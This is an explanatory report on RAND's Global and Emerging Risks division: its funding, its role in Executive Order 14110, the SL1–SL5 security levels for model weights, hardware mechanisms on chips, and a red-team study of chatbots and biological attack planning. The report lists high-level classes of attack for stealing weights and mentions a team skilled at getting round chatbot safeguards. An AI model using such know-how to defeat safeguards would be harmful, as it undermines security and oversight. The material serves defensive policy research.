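# RAND Global and Emerging Risks and its work on catastrophic and frontier AI risk

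## Who runs and funds RAND Global and Emerging Risks, and what part has it played in federal AI policy?

RAND Global and Emerging Risks is a research division of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organisation in Santa Monica, California. RAND has studied US national security and domestic policy for more than 75 years, and it manages four federally funded research centres on national and homeland security. The division is one of seven listed in RAND's *Leadership*, alongside units that work for the Army and the Air Force or on health and education. It studies what RAND calls "consequential challenges to civilization and global security", which in practice means advanced AI, biological threats, climate change and rivalry between great powers. Its AI research has covered how to prevent theft of the most capable models, whether chatbots help people make biological weapons, and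 how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) would affect international security.

Philanthropists fund much of the AI work, and several of them worry in particular that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2023, RAND staff also helped the White House write President Biden's executive order on AI. Together, the funding and the drafting help have led to a lasting accusation that a few rich donors bought a federal AI policy. Both are on the record, but the inference that the donors bought the policy is fairly weak.

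### Leaders and centres

The division took shape under Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in July 2022. He had previously directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the intelligence agencies, then served as founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and then led White House policy on technology and national security, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) therefore already knew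 Matheny when it began giving to RAND.

RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024) still described the division as "new" in December 2024, but at least one part of it, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), was running by September 2023 with Jeff Alstott as director. TASP produced much of RAND's early work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Alstott had been a programme manager at IARPA, then held posts at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council before joining RAND, a path that looks a lot like Matheny's.

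Jim Mitre led the division until January 2026. He had previously spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, where he ran the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. On 12 January he became RAND's chief research officer. According to RAND (2026), he leads all of the organisation's US-based research, sets its priorities and upholds its standards of quality and independence.

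RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) named Chorev as the division's next head on 12 March. He had been second in command of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff and had joined RAND only a year earlier as the division's deputy director. He holds degrees in political science and in law and diplomacy. The division employs many technical people, but its two most recent heads came from the national security bureaucracy, and it writes its reports mostly for officials there.

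Chorev oversees the research centres. The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), led by Sella Nevo, does the largest share of the AI work. RAND created it on 1 October 2025 by merging TASP with the Meselson Center, which had worked on biological threats. Joel Predd runs the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, Jude Blanchette runs the China Research Center, and Miranda Priebe runs a centre on US grand strategy. Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo jointly run a forecasting initiative, and Nidhi Kalra directs the Pardee Center, which studies policy over very long horizons.

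### The money

Since Matheny took over, Open Philanthropy has made at least seven gifts to RAND, totaling $46 million. It announced each gift separately, in notices such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists two of the later gifts as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

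| Date | Amount | What the money was for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | Launch of a technology policy training programme and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | The training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school, a new China centre | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5m | The training programme and the research fund | Good Ventures |
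| July 2024 | $5m | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | $6m | TASP | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5m | Same four uses as October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| No date given | $14m | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |

The grantmaker let RAND's president, Matheny, decide how to spend all seven gifts, whereas an ordinary research grant funds a named project with a budget and a deadline. Matheny used part of the money to start the training programme, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship.

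The total is therefore a poor measure of what the division has spent on AI risk. Open Philanthropy files $32 million of the $46 million under "potential risks from advanced AI", but some of that went to RAND's graduate school, which is outside the division, and some to the China centre, which is inside it but works mainly on Chinese politics and society. Only the $6 million for TASP went explicitly to an AI centre. The biosecurity figure is also uncertain. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile blog post, relayed a Politico report of a $10 million biosecurity gift in May 2023. That may be an early version of the $14 million figure or a separate gift.

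Open Philanthropy said it gave Matheny, RAND's president, this much latitude because his record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed it. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, recommended at least four of the seven gifts. He also sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic until he left to concentrate on Open Philanthropy.

A second large sum came through the Audacious Project, a fundraising collaborative at TED. In 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), so RAND's would be about $21 million if all the money went to the two partners. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets the goal of making it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to go through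 rigorous safety tests before release. RAND covers misuse, including biological weapons, and METR covers autonomy. RAND also supports related work with its own discretionary research funds, according to RAND's *Canary*.

The division names 19 philanthropic supporters. Some are general-purpose charities, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. Others (Coefficient Giving, Longview, Founders Pledge, Effektiv Spenden and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn) regularly fund effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Parts of the movement rank AI catastrophe among the top priorities. No AI developer is among the 19, but Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in the company. The Washington Examiner reported that Moskovitz's stake had reached about $500 million by 2025, and that he moved it to his charity to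 avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### Executive Order 14110

On 19 September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. The written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), argued that the government needed to see every stage of an AI model's life, from the hardware through the training run to the release. Alstott reasoned that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it in full, so oversight has to begin earlier. The testimony made six recommendations, four on AI and two on synthetic DNA. RAND does not class testimony as a research publication, and Alstott presented the views in it as personal.

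Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, about six weeks later. Section 4 was the part that bound companies. A firm that was training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model" (a broadly capable model that could also pose a serious security risk) had to send the government information about the training and the results of its safety tests. Set beside Alstott's list, the order looks like this:

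| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced AI chips report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report large clusters, with their location and computing power; the Commerce Department proposes reporting and identity rules for foreign customers of US cloud companies |
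| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations guard them against theft and leaks | Same 10^26 threshold; developers report what protection they have, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessors examine these models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of their own red-team tests (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour); no power to hold a model back |
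| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines verify their customers | A screening framework for suppliers, binding on buyers with federal life-science funding |
| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material over a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for signs of a pathogen | Part of the same framework |

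Alstott's proposals and Biden's rules cover many of the same topics, but Alstott's were stricter. He compared independent assessment of AI models to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which is close to a licence, while Biden asked only for paperwork. The most telling match is the figure 10^26, because it is so specific. Alstott described it as several times more computation than anyone had yet used. But the match doesn't establish who had the figure first. Alstott had recently worked in the White House, so ideas could have moved in either direction.

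Politico made the connection public in mid-December 2023. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, later summarised its report in a letter to Matheny. By his summary, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. According to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and described Matheny and Alstott as well known in effective altruism.

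Politico and the spokesperson disagree less than the tone suggests. Both say RAND staff were involved in the drafting. They differ on how much text RAND wrote and how much of that text was kept, which only the drafts could settle.

### Testing the Cruz letter

In a letter dated 13 September 2024, nearly a year after the order, Cruz demanded a full account of RAND's role, the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, and a list of federal grants and contracts related to AI or misinformation, all within two weeks. The letter is hostile, but it is also the most detailed public case against RAND, and it includes footnotes.

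Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order touches on five of the six subjects and leaves out the safe harbour. It also drops the independent assessment and the power to hold models back, which would have been the most intrusive parts of his recommendations.

Cruz also told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. This was out of date. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Anthropic announcement Cruz cited, lists Matheny among the first five trustees, on a one-year term, but he left in December 2023, nine months before the letter. According to a later Anthropic notice, which appears in the comments under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he left "to preempt any potential conflicts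 of interest" with RAND's policy work. Cruz would have had a better point about October 2023, when Matheny was a trustee and RAND staff were helping to write rules that would apply to Anthropic. That was a real conflict of roles, even without a financial interest, and by giving that reason for leaving, Matheny more or less conceded that it could look like one.

Cruz's figure of $16 million for 2023 matches the two gifts that Open Philanthropy filed under AI ($5.5 million and $10.5 million). Politico's "more than $15 million" appears to combine the $5.5 million gift with $10 million for biosecurity. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The personal ties were still close. Besides Moskovitz's investment and Muehlhauser's board seat, VentureBeat noted that Holden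 Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Cruz pointed to Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND who had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

The letter's larger charge was that AI safety rules were a cover for policing speech, and that RAND had experience policing it. The evidence Cruz cited for this has little to do with Global and Emerging Risks. He pointed to a report on the metaverse from RAND's Homeland Security Research Division and to two Department of Homeland Security contracts on misinformation, from September 2021 and June 2022, both before Matheny arrived. None of Alstott's six recommendations concerns speech.

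### Did the funders set the policy?

Cruz pointed to many connections but produced no message or memo in which a donor asked for a provision. He also cited the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy funds Horizon, and Matheny was on Horizon's board.

The same argument returned in April 2026, supported by records the Washington Examiner had obtained. They showed that Matheny, while in the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open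 Philanthropy was not covering a White House wage. Buchanan replied that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

The newspaper cautioned that donors often back people who already agree with them, and that seems the likelier explanation at RAND too. Matheny had spent years on the security risks of new technology before the first gift arrived, and Open Philanthropy gave that record as its reason for giving. If so, the donors did not need to tell anyone at RAND what to write. The money can still do harm, because donors who choose which experts get funding for a research centre, a fellowship and time to draft text for the White House change the advice a government hears, even if every one of those experts is sincere. Voters have no say in that choice. This is a complaint about whose views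 get a hearing, whereas Cruz was alleging something closer to donors buying the advice they wanted.

Cruz thought the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies". Reporting rules are indeed less of a burden for a firm with a large legal department. But the reporting threshold was above every model then in existence, so a start-up with a modest model did not have to report it to the government, and the companies closest to the threshold were ones like OpenAI and Anthropic. An incumbent might still welcome the rules, to avoid stricter ones or to look responsible. The order's text does not show which reading is right.

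### After the order

In April 2024, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned in a paper on generative AI and misinformation that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted the passage as evidence of RAND's agenda. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting duties that RAND staff had helped to draft.

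The division kept its access to Congress. In March 2025 Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", for instance in cyberspace (The Washington Times, 2025). The division's advice also widened beyond oversight of AI companies. RAND's newsletter announcing the merger that created CAST featured a study of how to get more electricity to data centres. The researchers counted 66 barriers, including slow permits and underused transmission lines, and estimated that their proposals could free 92 to 297 gigawatts of US power capacity by 2030. This advice could be as useful to an administration that wanted AI built faster as Alstott's could have been to Biden's.

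## How does RAND propose to protect AI models and chips, and who has adopted its proposals?

Executive Order 14110 set no minimum standard for how developers guarded their models, but RAND researchers were already working out what such a standard might contain. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out their proposal, and some of the biggest AI companies now use its terms in their own safety policies. Sella Nevo, who now runs CAST, wrote it with four RAND colleagues and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. The firm is now called Irregular and Lahav is its chief executive, according to Irregular's page on the study. Other RAND researchers have studied the chips that models run on, hoping the hardware could enforce some rules by itself.

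### Why anyone would steal the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without being monitored for misuse and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Theft also avoids nearly all of the cost of obtaining a model. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

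A model's weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few employees need to read the file itself. A model's design is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it.

### How the researchers built the scale

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current staff at frontier AI companies and six people from government national security posts. With the experts' help, they listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine classes: running unauthorised code, misusing stolen credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing access controls, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems, reaching supposedly isolated data or networks, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff. Most have a documented real-world precedent. For a few,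 the only evidence is that several experts said non-public cases exist, which outsiders cannot check.

The experts then rated each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on how feasible it was for five groups of attackers against an average technology company with basic defences. The ratings determined the level of most defences. If an attack scored above 1 for a group, the defence against it went in the level meant to stop that group. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker groups and higher for states, so a company that thinks only about criminals could easily overlook them.

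The table uses the attacker definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from CAST. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
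| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
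| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo and colleagues did not test the levels by building systems to each one and attacking them. The scale is therefore a good summary of professional opinion in its lower half but closer to an informed guess in its upper half.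 The definition of SL5 is cautious, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

### What SL3 buys, and what SL4 would add

Suppose a developer has fully met SL3. A researcher who falls out with the company can still work with its best model, but only through software designed to make copying the weights difficult, and the most sensitive actions need a second person's approval. An outsider who steals that researcher's login faces the same restrictions. A criminal group with ten professionals and a million dollars would probably also fail to steal the weights.

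The developer should not count on stopping an intelligence agency. A standard state operation has a hundred specialists, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. SL3 would defeat some of their attempts, but much of it depends on software working as intended, and these agencies hold stocks of flaws that the software's makers don't know about.

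SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware. One of them is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At an illustrative cap of one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes. The same cap would allow roughly 170,000 words of ordinary text through every second. Some of the experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal service.

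The experts agreed far more about confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it. Nevo and colleagues judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 also changes how the company operates. Staff face occasional integrity tests, the company vets its investors, and the security team can refuse compromises that other departments want. These measures take time and cause inconvenience, and the experts disagreed most about the most burdensome ones.

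### Who uses the levels

Google DeepMind has tied its policy to RAND's scale most explicitly. It added recommended security levels to its safety framework in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), each numbered level corresponds to the RAND level with the same number. The company adopts RAND's goals but leaves out the detailed lists of measures.

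Google DeepMind cites RAND's security levels but does not firmly commit to any of them. For models that could help people cause severe harm with biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends its own level "2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 once AI has substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 once AI can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. But it may accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because competitors protect similar models no better.

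Part of Google DeepMind's case for 2+ is also questionable. It argues that the people a model would help most with biological weapons mostly lack the skill to steal it. That is probably true, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

Anthropic recommends a higher level but does not promise it either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two points: when models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and when they can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Both recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some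 protections make sense only if competitors match them, since a careful company that stopped would leave less careful ones in the lead. This is a serious argument, though any developer could use it to justify weaker security.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shares RAND's general idea of matching protection to danger. However, its security requirements are attached to "High" and "Critical" thresholds for what a model can do, whereas RAND's levels measure which attackers a defence can stop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to RAND's approach. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which is roughly the group SL3 covers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts US companies' signatures on the code among the foundations for American rules.

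President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centres for military and intelligence use that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. SL5 has the same goal, but the plan's call applies to government facilities and does not bind private developers.

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo published in July, introduces his work as having "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs". This is fair as a claim about the terms labs use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and at least two of the leading ones measure themselves against RAND's scale. Companies do not publish whether they meet a given level, so that is much harder to find out. Lisa Thiergart, in the talk *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing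 SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Her estimate is one specialist's guess, but it puts the industry well short of the level Anthropic recommends for automated research.

### Making adoption compulsory

A thief needs only one poorly defended developer, so voluntary adoption has an obvious weakness. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched four options for AI:

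- Congress could pass a law setting security standards for high-risk developers, with inspections, government penetration tests and the power to suspend operations.
- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard.
- The industry could certify its own members through a consortium.
- Companies could keep regulating themselves, with more help from government on intelligence about threats, staff vetting and testing.

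Mitch and colleagues rate the law highest for security and compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on companies. They rate self-regulation lowest for security and compliance, and as the lightest burden. They don't choose between the options, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. But the voluntary options look inadequate if the worry is a foreign state stealing a model that could cause a catastrophe. A company could decline to join, and the organisers would be tempted to lower the standard to keep others in.

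RAND has also given more specific advice than its general security levels. Nevo said in the July 2026 interview that RAND had given the US government and frontier developers recommendations for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. He said such states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks, so a developer could spend heavily on software security and still lose its model weights to a bribed technician.

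### Can anyone reach SL5 in time?

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the measures could take years to implement. A developer would have to redesign its data centres and keep weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needed them to serve customers. A company that made these changes before its competitors could lose its lead.

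Anthropic's experience gives the objection some weight. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, after early discussions the company was sceptical in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the physical security those environments would need. Anthropic did not call the result SL5, and a prototype falls far short of a company working that way every day.

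RAND's researchers have a partial reply. They left out any measure that would need novel research or might prove infeasible, so the remaining obstacles are mainly engineering, money and time. A developer that starts the slowest work early would have less to do later, and each lower level stops some attackers in the meantime. Governments could also supply vetting and intelligence that companies lack. But the models that most need protection may still be built before that protection is ready. Anthropic thinks its models could automate or dramatically speed up AI research as soon as early 2027, well within the period in which it doubted that isolated networks would be practical.

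### Do open-weight models make theft irrelevant?

Some developers publish their models' weights. If an open-weight model matches a closed one a few months after the closed one's release, securing the closed model appears to delay wider access to its capabilities by only those months. Google DeepMind accepts a version of this argument and may lower its recommended security when public models with weaker protection can do much the same things. Nevo and colleagues likewise see no value in securing copies of a model that is already public.

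How much a delay of a few months matters depends on the model. For an ordinary chatbot, it may not matter much. But a model that speeds up AI research could help a thief build the next one, so a few months' access might become a lasting advantage. A delay also gives defenders time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for a biological threat. And a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can decide not to publish the weights, but that does little good if someone has already stolen them.

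The gap also depends partly on security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computation language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model's performance two years later takes about an eighth of the computation. A rival who steals the techniques can catch up without stealing the weights, and can reuse them in every later model.

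Insights are harder to protect, because they leak through conversations, documents and departing staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 such routes, six of them new to this problem. Their main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people know the whole of a valuable technique. At the higher security levels, this means restricting researchers' travel and communication. They don't settle whether keeping most insights secret benefits society, since the same technique may improve medicine in one place and weapons in another. The case for keeping weights secret is simpler, at least when the model is plainly dangerous.

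### Building rules into chips

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, and a rival training its own model needs far more chips. Chips are also easier to track than ideas. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A rule that applied to TSMC and its main customers would cover most new AI chips.

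Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that check or limit what its owner does with it. They are already in everyday use. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely for tampering with the chips in its data centres. The proposals for AI fall into two groups.

The milder proposals would have chips produce evidence of how they are used and where they are. A chip could count the operations it performs and sign the total with a secret key stored inside it, so that an inspector could verify the size of a training run without seeing the model or the data. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

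The stronger proposals restrict how chips can be used. Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and other RAND researchers described two of them in a January 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. With "offline licensing", a chip stops working at full capacity unless it periodically receives a new licence. With a "fixed set", a chip communicates at high speed only with a small group of designated other chips, which prevents the owner from wiring thousands together into a training cluster. The researchers suggested that the US could exempt chips with such limits from export controls. Foreign buyers could then get good chips for ordinary work without being able to assemble a frontier training cluster.

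Tampering is the main difficulty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, reports the results of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers each mechanism's feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions, so it is closer to a research agenda than to a specification a chipmaker could use. SL4 also relies on trusted hardware, but there the developer owns the machines and guards the building. An exported chip may belong to the party it is supposed to restrain, which can work on it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. The mechanism could still be useful if breaking each chip were slow and expensive, because a large training run needs thousands of them.

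Heim worked more directly on export controls in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which analysed a rule that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule left close allies largely free to buy advanced chips, limited sales to most other countries, continued to bar China, and extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. In his subtitle, Heim asked whether export controls could "create a U.S.-led global artificial intelligence ecosystem", a more ambitious aim than keeping chips from a rival. Countries subject to the limits would get more chips if they accepted American conditions, including security standards for their data centres. But they might resent the limits and turn to Chinese suppliers as those improved. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would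 rescind the rule.

Smuggling sustained interest in the narrower idea. CSIS describes chips from the US company Nvidia reaching China through grey markets, and allegations that the Chinese firm Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. In the month the diffusion rule was rescinded, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export. These might include regular location checks, and exporters would have to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. Location checks are among the easier mechanisms to build, and they can help even if they can be defeated. If a chip stops responding, or responds too slowly for the country where it is supposed to be, the exporter has a reason to investigate.

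## What has RAND found about AI and biological weapons?

In January 2024, RAND researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of chatbots at the time. By July 2026, Sella Nevo of CAST was saying that AI models were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. Models had improved greatly in that time, but RAND had also changed what it measured. Its early work tested whether a chatbot helped people write better attack plans, while much of its later work tested what a model could do by itself with laboratory software and machines.

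### The interim report

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) gave preliminary findings from a red-team exercise in which researchers played malicious actors planning an attack. They questioned several large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in fictional scenarios. Some replies were worrying because they discussed dangerous organisms and ways to obtain them. The researchers left open whether such replies would help an attacker in practice. RAND repeated this reservation in its newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), noting that harmful information was already easy to find online.

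Some of the press coverage was more alarming. The British news site TechRound, following a story in The Guardian, reported that chatbots could help plan an attack with a biological weapon, though it added that the models had not produced explicit instructions for making one. RAND's report came out about two weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

### The full red-team study

The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), added the missing comparison between teams with and without chatbots. Twelve teams of three each planned an attack in one of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The researchers aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience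 and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). At a two-day meeting, they heard the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, then scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's scores for biological and operational feasibility by taking the square root of their product, so a plan that scored high on one and very low on the other would get a low combined score.

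| Teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and chatbot A (4 teams) | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and chatbot B (4 teams) | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| All teams with a chatbot (8 teams) | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

The teams with a chatbot did 0.22 points worse on average, but if chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that big about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). No team, with or without a chatbot, wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. Chatbot B answered more freely, but its users had to keep checking its answers.

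Three extra teams with unusual mixes of skills tried one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of any team. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the meeting that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A half-point reduction would put it below the best regular team, which scored 5.11. The third team also got its knowledge of biology mostly from published papers, not from the chatbot.

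### Why the result does not rule out uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available resources. With twelve teams, the study could detect only a large uplift, of about one point on the nine-point scale. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the data did not rule out a moderate benefit. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would have needed a sample ten times larger to confirm a difference of 0.22 points. Scores also varied by far more than 0.22 points for other reasons, and those of the regular teams ranged from 1.98 to 5.11.

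The researchers acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), writing that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". A study of twelve teams can't establish that. The low scores are probably better evidence than the comparison between groups, because if a chatbot made planning easy, at least one team using it should have produced a workable plan.

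The study also assessed only written plans. Mouton and colleagues cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng's point that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. An attacker still has to do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught. Of the nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks in the 50-year database they consulted, only 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll was zero. So a chatbot that improved people's plans might lead to few extra attacks. The study would also have missed any help a chatbot might give in fixing a failed experiment, even if that chatbot was useless for planning.

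Both chatbots dated from the summer of 2023. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as a record of what those systems could do and as an early attempt to measure uplift with a comparison group.

### The case that models already raise the risk

RAND researchers soon sounded more worried. Two of them co-wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a commentary in Nature that urged governments to work out more quickly which risks mattered most and how to test for them. In August 2025, Casey Aveggio and RAND colleagues concluded in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* that biology currently favours the attacker over the defender.

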